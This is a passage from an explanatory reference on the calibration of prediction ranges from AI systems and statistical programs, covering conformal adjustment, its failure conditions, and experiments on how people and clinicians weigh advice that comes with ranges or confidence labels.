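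The method works because, if the next sale is of the same kind as the 19 past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th-lowest past score is 18 in 20, or 90%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the program. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, coverage with n past cases is at least the stated level and at most 1/(n + 1) above it, provided that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

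The rule needs at least 9 past cases for a level of 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of past cases that the user might have had. At the 90% level, a user with 19 past cases has about an 8% chance of getting widened ranges whose true coverage is below 80%. With 99 past cases, that chance is below 1%.

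Adding the same amount to every range works for houses of similar price, but not for a mixture of apartments and mansions. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of its range, so the adjustment multiplies each width instead of adding a fixed amount. Coverage had been 44% at best, and this brought it close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. In FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. At the 99% level, it also cut GPT-4o-mini's Winkler score from 238 to 109, so the gain in coverage far outweighed the extra width.

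Either version keeps what the original widths indicate about which cases are harder, which is useful when the ranges come from language models. All 11 models in QuantSightBench tended to give wider ranges where their errors were larger. In the clinical trial test, the quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's estimates with the narrowest ranges had an average error of 0.039, compared with 0.098 overall. The pattern Yaniv and Foster found among students seems to hold, at least loosely, for these models too.

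### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling past ones, and conditions change. Koyun also tested a statistical model trained on a trial registry, with 90% ranges adjusted this way. The ranges covered 90.6% of held-out trials from the same period, but 87.4% of trials that reported results later. When Koyun left out one field of medicine at a time and tested the model on that field, coverage was between 77% and 95%, depending on the field. A hospital that adjusts a dosing system's ranges using data from adults shouldn't expect the same coverage for children.

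The past cases may also be a poor sample from the start. *Forecasting Without Full Identification* (2026) applies the rank rule to simulations of blood clots, setting 90% ranges from the 46th of 50 past scores. It states that the coverage guarantee doesn't hold there, because the archive of simulations has its own structure and the researchers developed the model in hindsight.

Feedback, where a range influences the outcome it is checked against, is harder to detect. Suppose a seller sets the asking price from a valuation range and buyers bid around that price. The sale price then tends to land inside the range partly because the range was published, so the hit count overstates the program's accuracy. A dosing system has a similar problem if doctors always prescribe within its range and record the prescribed dose as the correct one. Checking the range requires an outcome it could not have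 influenced, such as a later blood level. Coverage can also be worse among the cases people choose to act on, such as the houses a company buys out of all those it values.

Ranges can have correct coverage on average and still fail for one group, like the kidney patients in the earlier example. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), one model's 95% ranges for birth rates contained every observation in 57% of populations, but fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of them. A user can run the adjustment separately for a group that matters, if it has enough past cases. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups with fewer than 15 cases, which is a lenient threshold because the rank rule needs 19 at their 95% level.

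More elaborate conformal methods don't always reach their target coverage on small samples. Sheng and colleagues compared nine of them on ratings given by language models. On four sets of about 200 cases, with half of each set used for the adjustment, one method's ranges for GPT-4o mini contained the true rating 69% to 79% of the time, against a target of 90%. Users should therefore keep checking how often the adjusted ranges contain the true value, on cases that weren't used for the adjustment.

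### Checks that need no record

When a system is new or outcomes take years to arrive, a user may be unable to check its past ranges against results, but can still ask for the range in several ways and see how it changes. The simplest step is to specify a confidence level in the request. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the level out of the instructions, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

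The user can then ask for a range at a second confidence level. For a normal distribution, a 99% range is about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% range, and the ratio is larger for distributions with long tails. If the two ranges are nearly the same, at least one of the labels is wrong. However, passing this test is little evidence that the ranges are wide enough. The three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95% widened their ranges as the level rose, but not by enough.

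Asking the same question repeatedly can also show that a range is too narrow. In one CausalDS problem, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three separate runs. A user who saw all three estimates would know not to trust a narrow range around any of them. Epstein and colleagues prove that if their hypothesis about slices is correct, repetition can also fix the range. For a 90% range, the user collects many replies and takes the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

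Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In another CausalDS problem, the true effect was −0.121, and all eight leading models gave ranges that missed it on all three runs. Claude Fable 5.1 put the effect near −0.017, with a range of about −0.048 to 0.013, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same estimate. Noise in the data had made the effect look weaker than it was, and repeating the analysis did not correct the error. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also found that, for three of four models on a multiple-choice exam, agreement among ten answers was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

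Another check is to remove an important input. If the user deletes a patient's kidney function from a dosing program, the range should widen, unless kidney function hardly affects that drug. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of confidence statements, using 500 multiple-choice medical questions and five models. One version added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy barely changed, and GPT-5 was slightly underconfident throughout. Another version replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models recognized the problem, but others persistently chose a wrong option with high confidence.

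Neither version removes clinical information. The warnings left every question as answerable as before, and replacing an option changes the list of answers but not the facts about the patient. The results show that some models' confidence stays high when no listed answer is right, which is dangerous in itself, but they don't show how a missing laboratory result affects a numerical range.

The clinical trial test comes closer, because Koyun ran each question with and without the treatment's name and description. Removing them raised Claude Sonnet 5's squared error by about a quarter, but its 90% ranges still contained the true result 69% of the time, almost the same as the 70% with them. The ranges probably widened roughly in step with the errors, but they were too narrow in both cases. A range should widen when an input is removed, but that doesn't show it is wide enough.

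A range that stays the same after the user deletes information isn't always too narrow, because the model may be able to infer that information from the remaining text. When the treatment was hidden in the protocols, Claude Haiku 4.5 still identified the class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Someone who deletes a patient's kidney function should therefore also delete any note that mentions dialysis.

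## Weighing the range against one's own estimate

After checking a range, a reader still has to combine it with their own estimate. Most people give their own estimate too much weight, as the average weight of advice of 0.39 suggests. They move slightly further toward the advice when a point estimate comes with a range, but the experiments provide little evidence that the range helps them tell good advice from bad.

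### What adding a range changes

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) provides the largest body of evidence, with 12 preregistered studies of 17,615 people recruited online in the United States. Participants first forecast a number, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range. The best guess was the same in both conditions. In one case it was 45 points, and the range of 30 to 60 had a 75% chance of containing the result. The adviser was a statistical model in ten studies and a person in two. The paper calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they are prediction intervals in the sense used here.

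In nine studies, participants chose item by item whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, with a bonus for accuracy. In Study 3 they made one choice for all games, and in Studies 10 and 11 they could revise their forecasts freely. The table shows the weight of advice for Studies 10 and 11, and how often people chose the advice for the rest.

| Study | Forecast | Stated level | Without range | With range | p |
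|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball points | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | .31 |
| 2 | Basketball points | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | .015 |
| 3 | Basketball points, one choice | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | .048 |
| 4 | Baseball hits | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | .52 |
| 5 | Baseball hits | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | .54 |
| 6 | Baseball hits, human adviser | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | .004 |
| 7 | Baseball hits | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | .12 |
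| 8 | Football points | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | .047 |
| 9 | Football points | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | .006 |
| 10 | Football points | 75% | weight 0.30 | weight 0.32 | .20 |
| 11 | Covid-19 deaths | 95% | weight 0.48 | weight 0.52 | .006 |
| 12 | Survey answers, human adviser | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | <.001 |
| 12 | Survey answers, human adviser | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | <.001 |

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. If ranges had no effect, at least 11 of 12 studies would show a difference in that direction only about 0.3% of the time. The exception is Study 4, where the difference was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. Participants in that study had no information about how many hits are normal, and 14% of them made very extreme predictions. Gaertig and Simmons therefore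 showed recent results to participants in the later baseball studies.

The effect is small. In Study 11, someone who first guessed 200,000 deaths and then saw a best guess of 146,000 would move to about 174,000 at a weight of 0.48 and to about 172,000 at 0.52. The formula used to calculate the weight can make a bigger difference when comparing studies. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the weight people gave a human expert's forecast was 0.55 when the researchers fitted one weight to all the revisions and 0.44 when they averaged the individual ratios.

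Where Gaertig and Simmons supplied good advice, the adviser's forecasts were closer to the outcome than the participants' own. Following the advice more closely therefore improved participants' forecasts, but most people still didn't follow it enough, whether or not it included a range.

### Good and bad advice gain equally

In Study 6, the human adviser's "best guess" was a random number between 13 and 26 hits, and participants' own forecasts were more accurate. Adding a range still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%, so it increased over-reliance.

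Study 7 compared good and bad advice. Some participants saw forecasts from a simple statistical model, and others saw the same forecasts shifted up or down at random by 5 to 8 hits. People chose the good forecasts about 8 percentage points more often, so they noticed some of the difference. But adding a range increased how often people chose the advice by about the same amount whether it was good or bad (p = .965 for a difference). From the reported averages, the share choosing good advice rose from roughly 34% to 36%, and the share choosing bad advice rose from roughly 26% to 28%.

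The ranges in that study extended nine hits on either side of the best guess, with a stated confidence level of 90%. If that level was right for the model's own forecasts and their errors were normally distributed, the same ranges around the shifted forecasts would have contained the outcome only about 67% of the time. Every participant had seen 15 earlier forecasts next to the actual results. In Studies 5 and 6, seeing such a record made people 4 to 5 points less likely to follow the adviser, but it didn't change the effect of the range.

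Study 12 tested whether the width of a range affects how persuasive it is, using ranges of about 5 or 6 points either side at 75% confidence and 7 to 10 points either side at 95%. The narrower and wider ranges were equally persuasive. However, both came from the same margin-of-error calculation and imply about the same spread, because the wider range also had the higher stated confidence level. A careful reader should therefore give them the same weight, so the result doesn't show that people ignore precision.

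Gaertig and Simmons set each best guess at random to be exactly right, 5 points too high or low, or 11 points too high or low. The "75%" and "95%" ranges both missed whenever the guess was 11 points off, which was two times in five, so each kind contained the true result only 60% of the time. Both kinds still made participants about 6 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. Participants had no past results from which to learn how often the ranges missed.

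People also rated the same best guesses as more accurate when they came with a range (about 5.7 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale). Gaertig and Simmons suggest that advisers seem more credible when they acknowledge that an event is uncertain. The added trust is reasonable when the range is sound, but language models' ranges are usually too narrow, so seeing one may make users trust an estimate too much.

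A range does help people see when their own estimate is far from the advice. In Study 11, people whose first guess lay outside the range gave the advice a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for similar people who didn't see the range. For people whose guess lay inside, seeing the range reduced the weight from 0.43 to 0.37. This analysis was exploratory, but in eight of the 11 studies that allowed it, seeing the range significantly increased how much people outside it followed the advice.

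People can reliably test their own estimates against the range only if its width is right. In Study 12, about 80% of first guesses fell outside the 75% range and 69% fell outside the wider 95% range. If a system labeled its 75% ranges "95%", more people would therefore have reason to think their own estimates unreasonable, and the system's overconfidence would make it more persuasive.

### Confident advisers

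In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had people sell advice in experimental markets. The advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell, even when each adviser was paired with customers. Competition among advisers increased their overconfidence.

In Radzevick and Moore's experiments, customers decided whose advice to buy, and advisers chose how much confidence to express. Gaertig and Simmons instead kept the best guess fixed, varied only whether a range came with it, and measured whether people followed the advice. Giving a range can therefore make an adviser more credible than giving a single number, even if people comparing two ranges still prefer the narrower one, as the preference for narrow ranges described earlier would predict. Gaertig and Simmons add that earlier studies found a preference for overconfident advisers mainly where people had little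 feedback on accuracy.

A nurse whose hospital has one dosing program is in roughly the same position as Gaertig and Simmons's participants. But someone who puts the same question to several chatbots can choose among them, and may settle on one whose ranges are too narrow.

### When an AI's range gets wider

Few experiments vary the width of an AI-supplied numerical range. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two, each with 80 US residents recruited online. In the first, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts, such as living space and local income. They then saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimates. The narrowest range extended 3% either side of its midpoint, and the widest extended 90%. The researchers made the midpoint's error proportional to the width, so a wider range was worse advice.

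The experiment also varied the stated source of the uncertainty. Half the participants read that it came from chance variation in prices, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. The distinction matters in principle because someone who knows a neighborhood well can fill a gap in the AI's knowledge but can't remove the effects of chance.

In the fitted model, people whose first estimate lay outside the AI's range gave the narrowest ranges a weight of about 0.87. For the widest ranges, the weight fell to about 0.57 when the explanation was chance and to 0.42 when it was ignorance. The difference between the two slopes was not statistically significant (p = .08), although the paper's conclusion describes a steeper decline for ignorance. People whose first estimate was inside the range gave it a weight of only about 0.24 to 0.33, whatever its width.

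These figures probably overstate how much people discount wide ranges, because Holstein and colleagues measured weight against the midpoint. Suppose someone guesses $200,000, the AI's range has a midpoint of $400,000, and the person always moves to the nearer end of the range. If the range extends 10% either side of the midpoint, they move to $360,000, a weight of 0.8. If it extends 40%, they move to $240,000, a weight of 0.2. If their first guess is already inside the range, they don't move at all. Much of the reported pattern could therefore come from people moving only to the nearer end, even if they trust wide ranges as much as narrow ones.

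In the second experiment, one group saw only the overall range. The other also saw separate labels, from "very low" to "very high", for uncertainty from chance and from ignorance. The average weight on the advice was 0.48 without the labels and 0.45 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who saw the labels, the average fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median when both were very high was 0, so people ignored the advice completely at least half the time. Again, they responded about equally to the two sources of uncertainty.

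Ignoring a very wide range sacrifices little accuracy. If someone's own estimate is good to within 30% and the AI's only to within 90%, at the same stated confidence level, the AI's estimate should get a weight of just 0.1. Neither experiment measured whether people's final prices were more accurate, although Holstein and colleagues cite three experiments by Marusich and colleagues in which information about uncertainty improved performance. The results show that people respond to a range's width when it varies greatly from one case to the next, but not how they respond when the width is misleading, as it was in Gaertig and Simmons's Study 12.

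### Following a confidence label

The clearest evidence on misleading confidence comes from labels attached to single answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's suggestion marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

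The researchers called a label calibrated if it gave high confidence to a correct suggestion or low confidence to a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with calibrated labels and by 2 points with miscalibrated ones. People whose first answer was wrong mostly accepted correct advice marked high confidence and mostly rejected correct advice marked low confidence.

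In the study, a calibrated label always revealed whether the suggestion was right, which is a stricter standard than calibration as this reference uses the term. A system that labels its answers "80% sure" and is right 80% of the time still gives some wrong answers with high confidence, so its users should expect a gain of less than 20 points. Each condition also used its own fixed set of puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

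Every participant saw both kinds of label mixed together. Of the 15 puzzles marked high or low, the label matched the suggestion's correctness on eight, barely better than chance. Participants followed the labels anyway. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness depended much more on its confidence than on whether that confidence was justified. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, compared with 2.21 for calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated advice.

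Moore (2026) reports in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who accepts confident answers and rejects hesitant ones would therefore tend to rely on a model too much on hard questions and too little on the easiest ones.

### When calibration isn't enough

Even when an AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, it can be hard to use if it fits badly with what the user already knows. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with a card game and 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the color of the picked card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability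 that the picked card was red, and could revise both answers.

In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated. One of these groups saw a fair sample of the cards, and the researchers biased which cards the other two saw. Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance of red for two piles, one of which is really 40% red and the other 60%. Its estimate is right on average but doesn't distinguish the piles. A person who sees a fair sample will tend to be more confident of red with the second pile, and that difference is missing from the AI's estimate. In the poorly aligned group, people saw too many red cards from the first pile and too few from the second, so their own confidence misled them in the cases where they needed it to correct the AI.

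Among people whose first guess was the one less likely to be right, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. The researchers then used answers from 302 additional participants to adjust the AI's confidence for a fourth group, so that it matched people's own confidence more closely. This adjustment cut the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 points.

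The game had two possible outcomes and no numerical range, so it is only an analogy for choosing a dose or a price, though a useful one. When a doctor moves away from the middle of a calibrated range, the move helps only if the doctor is right about which patients are unusual. Checking that requires a record of how the doctor's corrections turned out, even if the range itself has a good record.

### "I'm not sure, but"

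Chatbots often express confidence in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet. Some had no AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The phrase therefore did not indicate which answers were wrong.

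People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it never expressed doubt, and 74.8% of the time in the group that saw the phrase expressing doubt. Accuracy was 63.9% in the first group and 72.8% in the second, but people without any AI did about as well as the second group, at 74.2%. An impersonal version of the phrase, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

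A phrase expressing doubt, if placed at random, can improve accuracy only by making people more careful. Participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. In an exploratory analysis, the phrase raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% where the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% where the AI was right. Taking these figures at face value, adding the phrase at random improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the phrase would reduce accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

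An AI's expressed doubt is more useful when it reflects the probability the model assigns to its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimate the chance that each was correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its probability. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's probability, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

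The comparison suggests that warning people is different from informing them. Kim and colleagues' phrase made people check more everywhere, even where they had no need to, while Steyvers and colleagues' wording helped them decide which answers to doubt. A range can also help people decide which estimates to doubt if it is wider where errors are larger, but otherwise it mainly makes the estimates more credible.

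### Comparing two ranges

How much weight people give an AI's estimate depends on how confident they are in their own judgment and how accurate they think the AI is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used an AI's recommendations to help estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Those who were 50 points more confident in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.14 less weight. Those who thought the AI was 50 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.17 more. Either belief can be wrong, and writing the estimates down makes both beliefs easier to check.

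There is also reason to make one's own estimate before seeing the AI's range, since someone who reads the range first may lose track of how uncertain they were. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18. Raising the stakes made no clear difference to either effect.

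Gaertig and Simmons, Holstein and colleagues, Fregosi and colleagues, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez all had participants give their own answer first, so none of their studies shows that this order works better than the reverse. The full procedure below is also untested. It combines their findings with the arithmetic of weighting. The example is a homeowner and a valuation program that each give an 80% range.

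1. **Write down an estimate and a range before looking.** The homeowner writes $400,000, with a range of $360,000 to $440,000. The range should have the same stated level as the AI's, or the widths aren't comparable.

2. **Correct the AI's range for its record.** The program gives $420,000 to $460,000. If past sales show that its ranges need to be twice as wide, the homeowner should read this one as $400,000 to $480,000.

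3. **Check whether the two estimates are compatible.** If a and b are the distances from the middle to the end of each range, two sound and independent estimates should differ by less than √(a² + b²) about 80% of the time. Here that is about $45,000 with the program's original range and $57,000 with the corrected one, and the actual gap is $40,000. A gap of $100,000 would suggest a wrong input or a range that is too narrow, and the homeowner should look for the cause before averaging anything.

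4. **Work out the weight from the widths.** With a for one's own range and b for the AI's, the precision rule described earlier gives the AI a weight of a²/(a² + b²). The original range would get 0.8, for a final estimate of $432,000. The corrected range gets 0.5, for $420,000. People's own ranges are usually too narrow as well, but if both need widening by the same factor, the weight doesn't change.

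5. **Name the reason for any other move.** A good reason is a fact about the case that one side lacks, such as a new roof that isn't in the program's data. The narrowness of the range, the confidence of the wording and the length of the explanation are poor ones. A first guess outside the AI's range is a reason to look again, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

The formula in step 4 assumes independent errors. If the homeowner and the program both relied on the same recent sales, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original widths, the best weight for the program rises from 0.8 to 1, so the homeowner's estimate adds nothing. With the corrected widths, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging reduces the error less than it would if the errors were independent.

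People can check their reasons later if they record them with the first estimate, the AI's range and the final number. Once the sale prices are known, the homeowner's agent, who sees many sales, can compare each final number with what the weight alone would have given. If adjustments for a property's condition brought the number closer to the sale price and adjustments based on a feeling about the market did not, the agent knows to stop making the second kind.

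## Choosing a dose: experiments with clinicians

A doctor who chooses a radiation dose never learns what a different dose would have done for the same patient, so experiments on AI-assisted dosing mostly measure how far doctors move toward the advice, not whether they end up closer to the right dose. One radiotherapy study showed doctors the uncertainty around an AI's recommended dose. Experiments in intensive care included more doctors, but their AI recommended single doses without ranges.

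### A radiation dose with error bars

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked 13 radiation oncologists and trainees at two American hospitals to set doses for past patients. Nine of them each reviewed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight each reviewed nine patients with liver cancer (four did both), which gave 72 decisions for each disease. According to the supplement to the paper's preprint, only one of the nine who reviewed the lung patients specialized in lung cancer.

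Every patient was partway through treatment. For lung cancer, the doctors chose the size of the last 10 of 30 daily doses, between 1.5 and 4 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation). For liver cancer, they chose the size of the last two of five doses, between 1 and 15 Gy. The standard dose is 2 Gy for lung cancer and 10 Gy for liver cancer. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumor, but also more likely to damage healthy tissue.

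Each doctor first studied the scans and the treatment plan, chose a dose and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the output of ARCliDS, a program that Niraula and colleagues had trained on patients from earlier clinical trials. The output included a recommended dose with a margin of error, and plots with error bars of the predicted probabilities of tumor control and of complications across the range of possible doses. The doctors then chose again, on a new page that didn't show their first answer, and they couldn't go back.

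### How far the doctors moved

The doctors changed 41 of the 72 lung doses (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver doses (47%). Individuals varied widely; among those reviewing lung patients, some changed no doses and at least one changed all of them. Most tests found no overall shift in dose, partly because increases and reductions can cancel out. No comparison group answered twice without the AI, so the doctors may have made some of the changes even without it.

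The further a doctor's first dose was from the AI's, the more the doctor tended to move in the AI's direction (correlation 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver). Part of this is an artifact, because both quantities are measured from the first dose. A doctor whose first dose happened to be low would be further below the AI's dose, and would also be likely to choose a higher one the second time, even without seeing the AI's. The first and second doses correlated at 0.61 for lung and 0.77 for liver. If all three doses vary equally and the AI's is unrelated to the doctors', the artifact alone would produce correlations of about 0.3 for lung and 0.2 for liver. The observed correlations are well above these, so the AI very probably did influence the doctors.

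Doctors who reported more trust in a recommendation tended to settle on a dose closer to it, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. This is partly circular, because Niraula and colleagues calculated trust from four questions worth five points in total, and two of those points came from agreeing with the AI's dose.

Agreement between doctors rose but remained low, going from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few doctors and patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.20 lung figure runs from 0.04 to 0.58. Doctors who all move toward the same recommendation will also agree more, whether or not the recommendation is right.

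Two doctors never changed a lung dose. One was a trainee who wrote that several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The trainee did change two liver doses, including one from 7 Gy to 4 Gy when the AI recommended 4.2. The other was a prostate cancer specialist with 21 years' experience, who gave the AI the maximum trust score for every patient. Niraula and colleagues describe both as not believing in the lung system. The trainee's comment supports that description, but the specialist may have chosen doses close to the AI's from the start.

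Nobody knows which doses were right, so the researchers scored each one with the program's own predictions:

score = probability of tumor control × (1 − probability of complications)

The score is the chance of controlling the tumor without a complication, if the two outcomes are independent. Changing the dose raised the score by an average of 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for liver. Even if the program's predictions are accurate, the gain is at most about six patients in a thousand.

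Of the 41 lung changes, 31 raised the dose, and with it both probabilities, while 25 of the 34 liver changes lowered all three. The lung count is from the paper's text. A figure caption gives 32 increases and 10 reductions, which add up to 42, but the preprint gives 31 and 10, so the caption is probably wrong.

### What the error bars measured

ARCliDS averages the output of five models, and its error bars show the standard error of that average (the standard deviation among the five divided by √5). If the models' recommendations follow a normal distribution, the error bars are a confidence interval with only about a 63% chance of containing the average of all models that could be trained this way, and about a 30% chance of containing a sixth model's recommendation. How often they contain the best dose for the patient is unknown, because models trained on the same patients can all be wrong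 in the same direction.

After each case, the doctors said whether the uncertainty around the AI's dose seemed reasonable, too small or too large. A table in the preprint's supplement gives their answers for the 36 evaluations in which a doctor also left a written remark. Doctors found the uncertainty reasonable in 31 of these and unreasonable in five, but the table doesn't record whether they thought it too small or too large. Doctors who wrote remarks may not be typical.

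A few remarks criticized the display itself. One trainee thought a rise of 4 percentage points in complications was too low for an extra 10 Gy, "especially with such small error bars". For another patient, the same trainee asked for error bars in both directions, because some graphs had them only for tumor control and others only for complications. Another doctor noticed that the predicted risk of complications barely changed over a wide range of doses.

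The liver predictions had a more serious problem, because treatment had controlled the tumor in 95 of the 99 patients in the data, leaving the program almost no failures to learn from. At the recommended dose, it predicted a probability of tumor control above 0.9 for eight of the nine patients, and the figure hardly changed with the dose. Some doctors took this to mean that a lower dose would work about as well. The trainee who had rejected the lung recommendations wrote that "omitting last two fractions [doses] should be an option".

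A liver cancer specialist with 14 years' experience first chose 10 Gy for one patient. The AI recommended 9.6 Gy, but the specialist cut the dose to 3 Gy, citing a large rise in complications for a small gain in control. For another patient, the same doctor went from 8 Gy to 5 Gy when the AI recommended 7.8 Gy. The weight of advice in the first case is 17.5, but this doesn't measure reliance on the recommendation because the doctor was responding to the curves.

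The lower doses may have been reasonable, since these patients had already received three large doses. But a flat curve can mean either that the dose makes little difference or that the data contain too few failures to reveal its effect. Five models trained on the same 95 successes are likely to agree either way, so narrow error bars can't show which explanation is right. A range that reflected the lack of data would have been much wider at low doses, where the specialist most needed a warning.

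### From two curves to one dose

Another trainee used the lung curves to overrule the AI. The program recommended 3 Gy, but the trainee raised the dose only from 2 Gy to 2.2 Gy. At 2.2 Gy, the trainee read the probability of tumor control as 65% and of complications as 61%. Going to 3 Gy would add 2 percentage points of control and 3 of complications. On the program's own score, 2.2 Gy does slightly better than 3 Gy, at 0.25 against 0.24. In several other remarks, participants also questioned why the recommended dose didn't match the curves.

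The trainee's calculation used only the best estimates, but the error bars can change the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dose of 2.0 Gy gives a 0.60 chance of tumor control and a 0.10 chance of complications, while 2.6 Gy gives 0.70 and 0.18. The risk of complications is also less certain at the higher dose. Its error bar, which shows one standard deviation among the five models, extends up to 0.14 for 2.0 Gy and 0.30 for 2.6 Gy.

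| Complication risk used | Score at 2.0 Gy | Score at 2.6 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates (0.10 and 0.18) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Upper ends, one standard deviation (0.14 and 0.30) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Upper ends, one standard error (0.12 and 0.23) | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The best estimates favor 2.6 Gy, but a doctor who plans for the upper ends of the error bars, which show standard deviations, would choose 2.0 Gy. If the program shows standard errors instead, the bars are less than half as long and the same doctor would choose 2.6 Gy, even though the models and the patient are the same. A doctor who doesn't know which kind of bar is on the screen can't correct for the difference.

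Planning for the upper end of the range isn't always right. The score falls linearly with the risk of complications, so the expected score depends only on the average risk. If 0.18 is the average plausible risk at 2.6 Gy, that dose has the better expected score however wide the range is. If 0.18 is only the most likely value and the distribution has a long upper tail, the average will be higher. Once it passes about 0.23, 2.0 Gy has the better expected score, assuming the average risk at that dose is still 0.10.

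The score also ranks a patient whose tumor is controlled but who has a complication no higher than one whose tumor returns. Many doctors and patients would disagree. Suppose instead that the doctor weighs each outcome separately. Going from 2.0 to 2.6 Gy adds 0.10 to the chance of control and 0.08 to the chance of complications, so the higher dose is better if a complication is less than 1.25 times as bad as losing control of the tumor. At the upper ends in the second row of the table, the added risk is 0.16 and the limit falls to about 0.63. A doctor who thinks a complication is half as bad as losing control would choose 2.6 Gy in both cases. The error bars matter only to a doctor who thinks it is between 0.63 and 1.25 times as bad.

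### Single doses in intensive care

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often give intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. Doctors usually set a target, such as a certain blood pressure, and leave the bedside nurse to adjust the doses. AI systems for sepsis tend to recommend doses instead, so the experiments asked doctors to choose doses too. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's doses, or an AI's doses with a list of the factors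 that had influenced it most.

| Advice shown | Average difference in fluid dose (ml/h) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are relative to the doses of doctors who saw the same patients without advice. They were statistically significant when the advice came from the AI, with or without an explanation, but not when it came from other doctors' doses. This doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues, because the AI and the other doctors recommended different amounts. Adding an explanation had no clear effect. Doctors who rated the explanations useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely than those who rated them useless.

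Advice made doctors' prescriptions more spread out when the recommended dose was higher than they would have chosen unaided, and more alike when it was lower. One possible reason is that a dose can't go below zero, which leaves less room for disagreement at the low end.

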